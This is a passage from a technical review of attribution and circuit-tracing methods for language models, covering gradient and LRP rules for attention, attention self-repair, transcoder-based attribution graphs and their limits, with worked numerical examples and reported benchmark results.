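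The last two differ only in the routes they include. The direct score is |k(c · w)/s|, added up over all the tokens the model gets wrong, where k is the neuron's activation, w is the vector it writes, c is the difference between the output directions of the two tokens, and s is the normalisation factor. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks that the repaired models solved.

| Model, language | Input × gradient | Contrastive gradient | Direct score |
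|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

The direct score was significantly better than both alternatives in three of the six settings (both OpenCoder-8B settings and Rust for MiniCPM5-1B) and never significantly worse. Neurons chosen by the direct score also needed smaller changes, with a median of 7 to 24 per cent of the length of the neuron's original vector, compared with 9 to 55 per cent for the other two scores. Gu and colleagues suggest that large changes do more harm because the later layers then respond in ways the calculation doesn't predict. This fits OpenCoder-8B, which had the largest changes and the largest losses, but on OxCoder-9B fairly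 large changes caused no significant loss.

Gu and colleagues calculate each repair along the direct route, which favors a score that covers only this route, so the result does not show that the gradient is a worse explanation of why the model wrote outdated code. A gradient may rank a neuron highly because later layers amplify its output. That amplification is a real part of the neuron's influence, but this repair formula cannot use it.

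Even the direct score is an imperfect guide to where a repair should go. Gu and colleagues also calculated the best repair when every neuron in a layer could change, and identified the neurons that contributed most to it. Of all the neurons in either this group or the group with the highest direct scores, only 15 to 20 per cent on average were in both. The direct score depends on what a neuron already writes, whereas a repair can make any active neuron write something new.

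## Attention: attributing through weights that depend on the input

A change in the residual stream that reaches an attention layer can alter what the layer copies from a position and which positions it copies from. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they credit a change in which positions the layer copies from.

At each position, an attention head computes a query q. It also computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every position j that it can read. All three are linear functions of the (normalised) residual stream. The head then combines them:

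aⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d  (scores)

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)  (weights, from the softmax)

o = Σⱼ sⱼ · vⱼ  (output)

Here d is the dimension of the key vector. A token can affect the output through its value (the value route) or through the scores (the weight route). The product sⱼ · vⱼ combines the two routes, so they interact as in the multiplicative loop. The weights add up to 1, so a token that gets more weight leaves less for the others.

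### A two-token example

Suppose a head reads two tokens, and each value is a single number. Token 1 has a score of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and a value of 4. Token 2 has a score of 0 and a value of 8. The weights are then ¾ and ¼, and the output is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5.

Replacing token 1 with a neutral token, whose score and value are both 0, makes both weights ½ and lowers the output from 5 to 4, so token 1 has a total effect of 1. Starting from the neutral token, restoring only token 1's value keeps the weights at ½ and raises the output from 4 to 6, an effect of 2. Restoring only its score lowers the output from 4 to 2, an effect of −2, because weight moves from the other token, whose value is 8, to one that contributes nothing. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which is the extra weight of ¼ multiplied by the restored value of 4.

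Masking token 1 instead gives token 2 all the weight and raises the output to 8, so the effect of having token 1 in the text is −3. A token's effect can therefore change sign depending on whether we replace the token or take it out of the softmax.

### Two LRP rules for attention

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient × input does not conserve relevance in an attention head. The discrepancy is twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights, multiplied by the gradient at the output. The factor of two arises because each score is the product of a query and a key, and gradient × input assigns the score's full relevance to each. In the example, the covariance is −0.82.

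Their method, CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), detaches the weights and treats attention as a linear layer:

R(vⱼ) = (sⱼvⱼ / o) · R(o)

This is the signal-take-all rule from LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate. It conserves relevance, apart from what a stabiliser absorbs, but assigns none to queries and keys. As with Mamba's detached gates, a token with a value of 0 gets a score of 0, even if it draws attention away from other tokens.

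Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the weight route. Their method divides the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value:

R(sⱼ) = R(vⱼ) = (sⱼvⱼ / 2o) · R(o)

With vector values, R(sⱼ) is the sum of such terms over the entries of the vector. The weights' share then passes through the softmax to the scores:

R(aⱼ) = aⱼ · (R(sⱼ) − sⱼ · Σₖ R(sₖ))

Each score's relevance again splits equally between the query and the key. Arras and colleagues derive the softmax rule from the chain rule and show that it is ordinary gradient × input.

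The table treats token 1's score as one input and leaves out token 2's score, which is 0 and receives nothing.

| Method | Token 1: value | Token 1: score | Token 2: value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −0.82 | 2 | 4.18 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.41 | 1 | 2.09 |
| IG from zero scores and values | 2.52 | −0.48 | 2.95 | 5 |

AttnLRP correctly shows that token 1's score lowers the output, but its attributions add up to less than half of the output. The product rule conserves relevance, assigning 2.5 to the values and 2.5 to the weights. The loss happens at the softmax, which receives 2.5 and passes on −0.41, while the other 2.91 goes to a bias term.

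Achtibat and colleagues defend this bias term by arguing that a softmax over N scores of zero still outputs 1/N at each position, and no input accounts for that constant. They count the bias's share of relevance as preserved because the original formulation of LRP treated biases as extra units. This is a reasonable convention, but it means a token's relevance isn't a share of the output. If all the attention scores were zero, half of the head's relevance would go to the bias.

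In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the existing methods they tested on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and that it took about as much computation as a single backward pass. They measured faithfulness by removing inputs in order of relevance. The method also scores internal neurons, and in one example they changed a model's answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" by disabling one neuron and activating another.

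A later comparison supports the claim that AttnLRP improves on plain gradients. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) measured comprehensiveness, or how far a prediction falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Across five Llama and Qwen models and six text datasets, comprehensiveness averaged 0.69 for AttnLRP, 0.44 for gradient × input and 0.40 for IG.

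### LRP compared with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is a form of occlusion that removes one token at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines two reasons why LRP's results might differ from those of leave-one-out.

The relevance that AttnLRP's product rule assigns to each factor depends on the order of multiplication. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the rule assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the third. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule assigns 12 to the first number and 6 to each of the others. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to every factor in both cases.

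You et al. tested this on digit images with a small attention network that had no softmax, so they could change the order of multiplication without changing the function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. IG gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so consistency between versions doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's rule can be inconsistent, but it is only indirect evidence about ordinary transformers, because standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering.

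*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP rules for single tensor operations, so they cover any architecture built from those operations without a new rule for every type of module. However, rules at this level are exposed to the ordering problem. You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units instead, but they did not develop such a rule.

The other possible reason is the softmax rule. For this test, You and colleagues used the language model BERT, fine-tuned on short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They calculated leave-one-out scores by masking each word. The table's removal score is the same kind of measure as in the Mamba experiments, so higher is better.

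| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Detaching the weights raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 on the short sentences but makes almost no difference on the full reviews. You et al. then switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in a subset of layers at a time. The largest gains came from the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on the short sentences.

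They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the product rule. CP-LRP skips the softmax and also gives the values all the relevance instead of half. Either change could have improved the correlation.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard because it is a poor guide to the effect of removing many words. On the full reviews, its removal score is less than half that of either LRP method. A long review usually expresses the same opinion several times, so deleting any one of the words that express it may change little. CP-LRP's higher correlation on short sentences is evidence that it better predicts the effect of single deletions, but not necessarily that it better explains the model.

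### Position as an input

A transformer can use word order only because it receives information about position. Some models add a position vector P to each token's vector E before the first layer. LRP then divides the relevance of each entry of the sum between E and P in proportion to their values. If an entry of E is 3, the same entry of P is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token receives 6 and its position receives 2.

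*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that leaving out the position's share breaks conservation in such models. In the example, the reported relevance would be 6 instead of 8. But whether conservation breaks depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues attribute relevance to the sum of the token and position vectors, which keeps the total but doesn't show how much of it comes from position.

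Many recent models, including Llama, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Position therefore affects the output only through the attention weights. CP-LRP detaches those weights, so it can't assign any relevance to position. Bakish and colleagues extend AttnLRP by assigning half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to its rotation. They collect this relevance separately in each layer and add it to the token's own score.

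On multiple-choice questions with LLaMa 3-8B, the full method scored 0.377 on a test that adds tokens in order of relevance, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP and 0.374 for position relevance alone. On next-token prediction, the full method scored 0.562 and AttnLRP scored 0.559.

These gains are weak evidence about position itself. In a rotary model, a token's position score is half the relevance of its query and key, so it also reflects how much the token's content matters through the weights. The method also keeps only positive contributions, so its final scores need not add up to the output even where its rules conserve relevance. On film reviews with LLaMa 2-7B, the full method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP scored 0.779, but the method scored 0.759 without the separate positive totals for each layer. Much of the gain may therefore come from how Bakish and colleagues add up the relevance.

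### Attention self-repair

The redundancy that makes leave-one-out unreliable for long reviews also occurs inside a single attention head. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.98. Removing the first position's score from the softmax moves most of its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output falls by only about 0.02. Removing only the second score has the same effect. Removing both leaves only the third position and lowers the output by 0.98, about 25 times the sum of the separate effects.

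Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It happens within the softmax, unlike the repair by later layers. They compare it with Pearl's firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Together the soldiers caused the death, but stopping only one of them wouldn't have saved the prisoner.

The gradient has the same problem. If gⱼ is the slope of the model's output z with respect to the weight sⱼ, then the slope with respect to the score is

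∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term is small if position k has little weight or if its information has nearly the same effect as position j's. In the example, the slope for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.01, although the slope for its weight is 1. Components that set the queries and keys therefore receive little credit. AtP*'s query-key fix doesn't change this, because it calculates exactly the effect of changing one query or key, and that effect is also small.

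To see how common the pattern is, Edin and colleagues examined the most influential 1 per cent of attention weights. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes g at all such positions were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, though the exact counts depend on these thresholds. More direct evidence comes from removing the two largest scores in the selected cases. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

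### An interaction-aware backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose a method called gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal, and uses the slopes of this flatter softmax.
- It detaches the normalisation factor.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values that depend on the input, as AttnLRP does.

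At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used, the weights in the example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The product of weights that determines the first score's slope rises from about 0.01 to 0.04. The third position now has enough weight for the slope to reflect the difference between its value and the others. Edin and colleagues chose this change by experiment because it approximated joint removals well, rather than deriving it from the joint effect.

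The first experiment used GIM to choose circuits, replacing the ordinary backward pass in edge attribution patching. A public benchmark scored the circuits by performance ratio, which measures how much of a model's performance remains when only the chosen circuit is active. GIM averaged 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG, 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching and 0.27 for random choices. It had the highest ratio in ten of the 11.

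A ratio above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, presumably because they leave out components that make the right answer less likely. The benchmark also measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, and GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG there. GIM may therefore be better at telling helpful from harmful components than at measuring how much each contributes, which fits Edin and colleagues' explanation of the difference.

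They also used GIM to score input tokens. On the Llama and Qwen models, its average comprehensiveness was 0.69, the same as AttnLRP's. Its average sufficiency was slightly better, at 0.36 compared with AttnLRP's 0.39. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when only the highest-scoring tokens remain, so lower is better.

Removing each change in turn shows which ones produce the benefit. The table shows the published results averaged over five models and six datasets. One of these models is from the Gemma family, so the averages differ slightly from those above.

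| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without detaching the normalisation factor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of GIM's improvement comes from the two changes it shares with earlier forms of LRP, and its softmax correction for self-repair makes the least difference. Normalisation matters so much because, as Ali and colleagues explain, doubling the input to a normalisation layer barely changes its output, so gradient × input passes on almost no relevance. The fraction passed on is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant in the normalisation formula. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this is about one millionth. Edin and colleagues ran this comparison only for input tokens, so the softmax correction could still matter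 more for choosing circuits.

Halving is also a rough correction. It is right for a component that affects both factors of a product in proportion, but a component that affects only the query gets half the credit it should. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that the joint effect is a different quantity from the individual one. The small gradient correctly measures the effect of changing a single score. GIM assumes that a perturbation always changes all the interacting scores, which may be false for a component that affects only one.

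### Freezing the attention weights

Freezing the attention weights during a forward pass directly tests how much of an effect runs through them. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used pairs of inputs that differ in a few words, such as a positive and a negative film review. They copied the residual-stream state for one part of the sentence, at one layer, from one run into the other and measured the change in the log odds between the two answers. To isolate the effect that doesn't run through the attention weights, they repeated this with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the run that received the copied state.

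They did this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across six small language models and tasks that included verb agreement, sentiment and factual recall. Summed over all these sites, copying the whole state with attention frozen kept 0.90 of its effect. Holding the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, therefore seems to lose little for this kind of change.

The figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of a word's influence runs through values. The copied state already contains the results of attention in earlier layers, which the experiment did not freeze, and near the output there is little attention left to freeze. Effects through the attention weights can also cancel between sites when summed. The result could differ on tasks where a word mainly determines where later layers attend.

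The same paper describes a case in which attention weights matter much more. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying the part of the state along that direction from one input to another produces the first input's answer. Freezing attention removed 0.39 of the summed effect of these learned directions. The median share removed per model was between 0.57 and 0.72 on two kinds of grammatical task, one of which tests words such as "ever" that need an earlier word like "no". On verb agreement, the median was only 0.16 to 0.26.

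In a film-review example, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The learned direction produced 86%, but only 9% when attention was frozen.

Copying part of a state from one input to another can change the output more than copying the whole state, because the rest of the state can cancel that part's effect. Suppose a state has two entries, and an attention score rises by 1 for each unit of the first. The states for two inputs differ only in the second entry, by 2, so copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged. Copying only the part along the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (1, 1) and raises the score by 1. Copying the rest of the difference, (−1, 1), as well would lower the score by 1 and cancel this rise.

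Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess over whole-state copying to the training objective, which rewards a larger effect. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. So when a direction has been trained to change the answer, a large effect through attention weights is weak evidence that the model normally uses that route.

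## Attribution graphs: fixing the nonlinear parts to isolate direct effects

An attention head is linear once its attention weights are frozen, but most paths through a transformer also pass through MLP layers, which are nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method that replaces the MLPs and freezes the other nonlinear parts, so that the direct effect of one internal feature on another can be calculated exactly.

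### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a separately trained network that reads an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce its output. Training penalises activity, so only a few of its many units are active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas, whereas a single MLP neuron tends to respond to several unrelated ones. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

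a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of D_{k→ℓ} · a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output, and E and D are the encoder and decoder weights. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. The error was 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer research model, but replacing all of that model's MLPs with its transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

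To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant, called an error node. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model matches every output of the original on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The equation y = 1.75x likewise matched the one-unit loop even though it has no feedback.

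### Edges as direct effects

A feature writes its activation times a fixed vector into the residual stream. Before another feature reads the stream, only additions, attention heads with frozen weights and divisions by frozen factors can act on that vector, and all of these are linear. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is therefore

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} is the derivative of t's input, before the JumpReLU, with respect to a_s. The edges into t add up to that input exactly.

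One backward pass gives all the edges into t. It starts from t's encoder vector and treats the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. Multiplying the gradient at each earlier layer and position by what a source feature writes there gives the edge from that source. Because the MLP outputs are detached, no gradient passes through any feature in between. Unlike GradDrop, which detaches only one layer at a time, this pass isolates the direct effect.

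An effect is "direct" here if it doesn't pass through another feature. A direct edge can still sum many routes through attention heads, and which effects count as direct depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output shortens from 3.7 edges to 2.3. Some effects that are indirect in the per-layer graph are therefore direct in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does pass the signal back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

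### Influence through the graph

Suppose a graph has three nodes: a token, a feature and the logit. The edge from the token to the feature is 4, the edge from the token to the logit is 3, and the edge from the feature to the logit is −1. The token contributes 3 to the logit directly and −1 through the feature, for a total of 2.

To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues use a different quantity. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The token's edges become 1 to the feature and ¾ to the logit, and the feature's edge to the logit becomes ¼. A node's influence on the logit is the sum over all routes of the products of these edges, which is ¾ + 1 × ¼ = 1 for the token and ¼ for the feature. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

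B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is the series used for networks that settle, without its first term. Here it always has a finite number of nonzero terms, because a graph without cycles has a longest path.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If the feature's edge to the logit were +1, the logit would be 4 instead of 2, but the influences would be the same. The influences can guide which nodes to examine, but they can't replace the signed contributions.

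Error nodes have influence too. If one supplied half of the feature's input, the token's influence would fall to ⅞ and the error node's would be ⅛. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the input tokens. In one example it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence on the logits, then keeps the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On a prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95 per cent to the default 80 per cent reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph explains, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

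An earlier method, from *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), kept the signs. It also combined transcoders with fixed attention, and the paper proved that the contributions of all the nodes without inputs add up to the output. The method prunes weak nodes during the backward pass, so paths through a removed node no longer count towards the scores of earlier nodes. On 20 prompts, this recovered more of the output than pruning after the backward pass. Taken literally, though, the rule removes any node whose signed score is below the threshold. In the three-node graph, it would remove the feature, whose score is −1, and the remaining graph would account for 3 when the logit is 2.

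### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand and traced the edges between the groups. Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote a group that makes the model say "Austin". The word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, which promote the same group. The graph contains the intermediate step through Texas, as well as a shortcut that skips it.

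To test this in the original model, they pushed each group to a negative multiple of its activation:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

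They also took California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas ones. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital.

Some of these agreements are stronger evidence than others. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let only later layers respond. Effects on features before that layer then match the graph's direct edges automatically. An intervention therefore really tests only the effects over several steps, especially the effect on the answer.

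Other interventions fit less well. For "36+59=", suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they use negative multiples instead. They suspect their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

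Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. Total influence on the output predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the direct edge alone. The graphs are thus useful beyond a few chosen examples, but Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What the frozen parts and error nodes hide

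Each graph explains the model's prediction of one next token in a single forward pass, and it treats tokens the model has already generated as ordinary input. It also leaves out three kinds of influence within that pass.

Attribution graphs don't explain how the model chooses where to attend. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

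Error nodes also hide some of a token's influence, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Any effect the token has through them is therefore not attributed to it. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Third, graphs include only active features, so they leave out features that matter because something suppressed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and a standard graph of a confident answer omits them.

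The frozen parts would also respond to a real change, as the weights did in the two-token attention head. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The responses differed most in size, possibly because the replacement's normalisation can't adjust. The comparison also froze attention in the original model, so it leaves out any further difference that would appear if attention could respond. Their feature interventions froze attention too.

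### Explaining the attention scores

Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing attention route. A head's score is a product of the residual stream at the query position and the residual stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

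Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Each term assigns credit to a pair of features, so the product doesn't have to be split between them and there is no need to choose between LRP-all and LRP-half. That choice is still necessary to score each feature individually.

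The user also needs to know which attention heads carry an edge. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into one term per head, plus terms for the MLP and the residual connection. However, MLPs are no longer linear in this graph, so the edges through them are only gradients at one point.

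In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", only within those heads' scores, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic aunts' names. They had to intervene in 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze attention in the other heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen. This would be the Hydra effect in attention, which a frozen graph can't include.

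The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to broadly similar features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. On the yellow prompt, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". The difference between the answers therefore depended heavily on where the heads attended, which the original graphs hold fixed. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the question.

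For the multiple-choice question, the heads that find B respond to "correct answer" features on the option 1945, as the researchers had guessed. How the model computes those features is still unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs those features receive from other words. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions, and someone has to inspect the other positions by hand to see why a head did not attend to them.

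### Tracing without a replacement model

Two methods from 2026 avoid training transcoders and the errors that transcoders introduce. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for finding what caused an attention head to attend from one position to another. ACC++ splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, each with one direction for queries and one for keys. A candidate cause, called a signal, is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

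ACC++ scores each signal by applying IG to the attention weight after the softmax, so the score accounts for competing positions. It then removes the highest-scoring signals until the weight falls below a threshold. When it removes signals from the query side, it holds the keys fixed, and vice versa. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a graph of why each head attended where it did. Anthropic's original graph instead shows what heads copied and takes their attention as given.

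*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) covers both kinds of route. Its method, UNPACK, starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit and passes that credit backward. At an attention head, it splits the credit equally between the query, key and value routes, then divides each third among the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed. At an MLP, it does the same through individual neurons.

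| Method | Held fixed | Why heads attend | MLPs | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Attention weights, normalisation, errors | Not traced | Transcoder features | Changing features in the original model |
| Kamath and colleagues | Attention weights, when computing edges | Pairs of features | Gradient at one point | Changing features within selected heads |
| Franco and colleagues | Keys when removing query signals, and vice versa | Signals, with softmax competition | Trace stops there | Overlap with patching circuits, removal of signals |
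| Chen and colleagues | All values from the original run | Query and key routes, one position at a time | Neurons | A known circuit, removal of components |

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on the name task with John and Mary. For Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version of the method. The ACC++ graphs overlap substantially with circuits found by activation patching. Removing some of the signals ACC++ chose often changed performance on the task while hardly altering the residual stream. This is more informative than the drop in attention weight when the signals are removed, which isn't independent evidence because ACC++ selects signals for that effect.

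The graphs also differed between prompts. In GPT-2, one head that finds the right name received a "second item in a pair" signal when that name came second, and more general cues when it came first. A language model generated these descriptions, though, and only 31 to 63 per cent of signals, depending on the model, had one that passed a statistical test.

Chen and colleagues used the same task. On 100 prompts with GPT-2, UNPACK gave the correct name more credit than the first mention of the other name in 99 per cent of cases. Versions that followed only the key route did so in 55 to 78 per cent. Because part of this credit reflects copying of the name, Chen and colleagues also explained the wrong name's score and compared its two mentions. The first mention received 22 per cent of the credit, while the second, which is known to trigger suppression of that name, received only 7 per cent.

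UNPACK also found three connections between heads that earlier patching experiments had identified, with the expected heads at a median rank of 3 or better. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores for how strongly components feed later layers correlated with the damage from cutting those connections (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96). This supports the scores that UNPACK starts from, but it doesn't test how UNPACK finally divides credit among routes. The equal thirds are a convention, like the even splits in LRP.

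Cancellation is a problem here too. Suppose two components contribute 10 and −9 to a score, and UNPACK has a credit of 1 to divide between them. Dividing it in exact proportion would give them 10 and −9, and this amplification would build up over many layers. UNPACK therefore divides each contribution by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 15.2 here. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59, and 93 per cent of the credit is lost. Without this limit, on ten test prompts, the second mention of the wrong name received more credit than the first, which reversed the main finding.

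## Generated text: influence that returns through the model's own output

Attribution graphs treat the preceding text as fixed. In a long answer, though, the model wrote most of that text, sampling each token from the probabilities it computed. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the final answer by changing what the model writes before reaching it.

### What a backward pass over finished text omits

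Suppose a prompt contains a clue, and the model writes one line of reasoning, either A or B, before it answers. The table gives the probabilities.

| | Writes A | Answers 7 after A | Answers 7 after B | Answers 7 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the clue | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.865 |
| Without the clue | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Removing the clue lowers the chance of answering 7 from 0.865 to 0.22, a total effect of 0.645. If the line of reasoning stays the same, whether A or B, removing the clue lowers the chance by only 0.05, which is the direct effect. The rest is feedback-mediated. The clue raises the chance of writing A by 0.7, and writing A instead of B raises the chance of answering 7 by 0.85, which gives 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595.

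A backward pass from the answer runs over the finished text and treats the tokens of line A as inputs. Their relevance therefore stays with them and never reaches the clue that made the model write them. The same thing happened in the one-unit loop when h₂ was a separate input. No gradient leads from a token back to the computation that produced it, because sampling is discontinuous. A slight change to the prompt's vectors changes the probabilities smoothly, but the token stays the same until it switches to another one.

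The average outcome does have a gradient. If x is an input, r the intermediate text and y(x, r) the chance of the answer after r, then

d/dx E[y] = Σᵣ p(r|x) · ∂y(x, r)/∂x + Σᵣ y(x, r) · ∂p(r|x)/∂x

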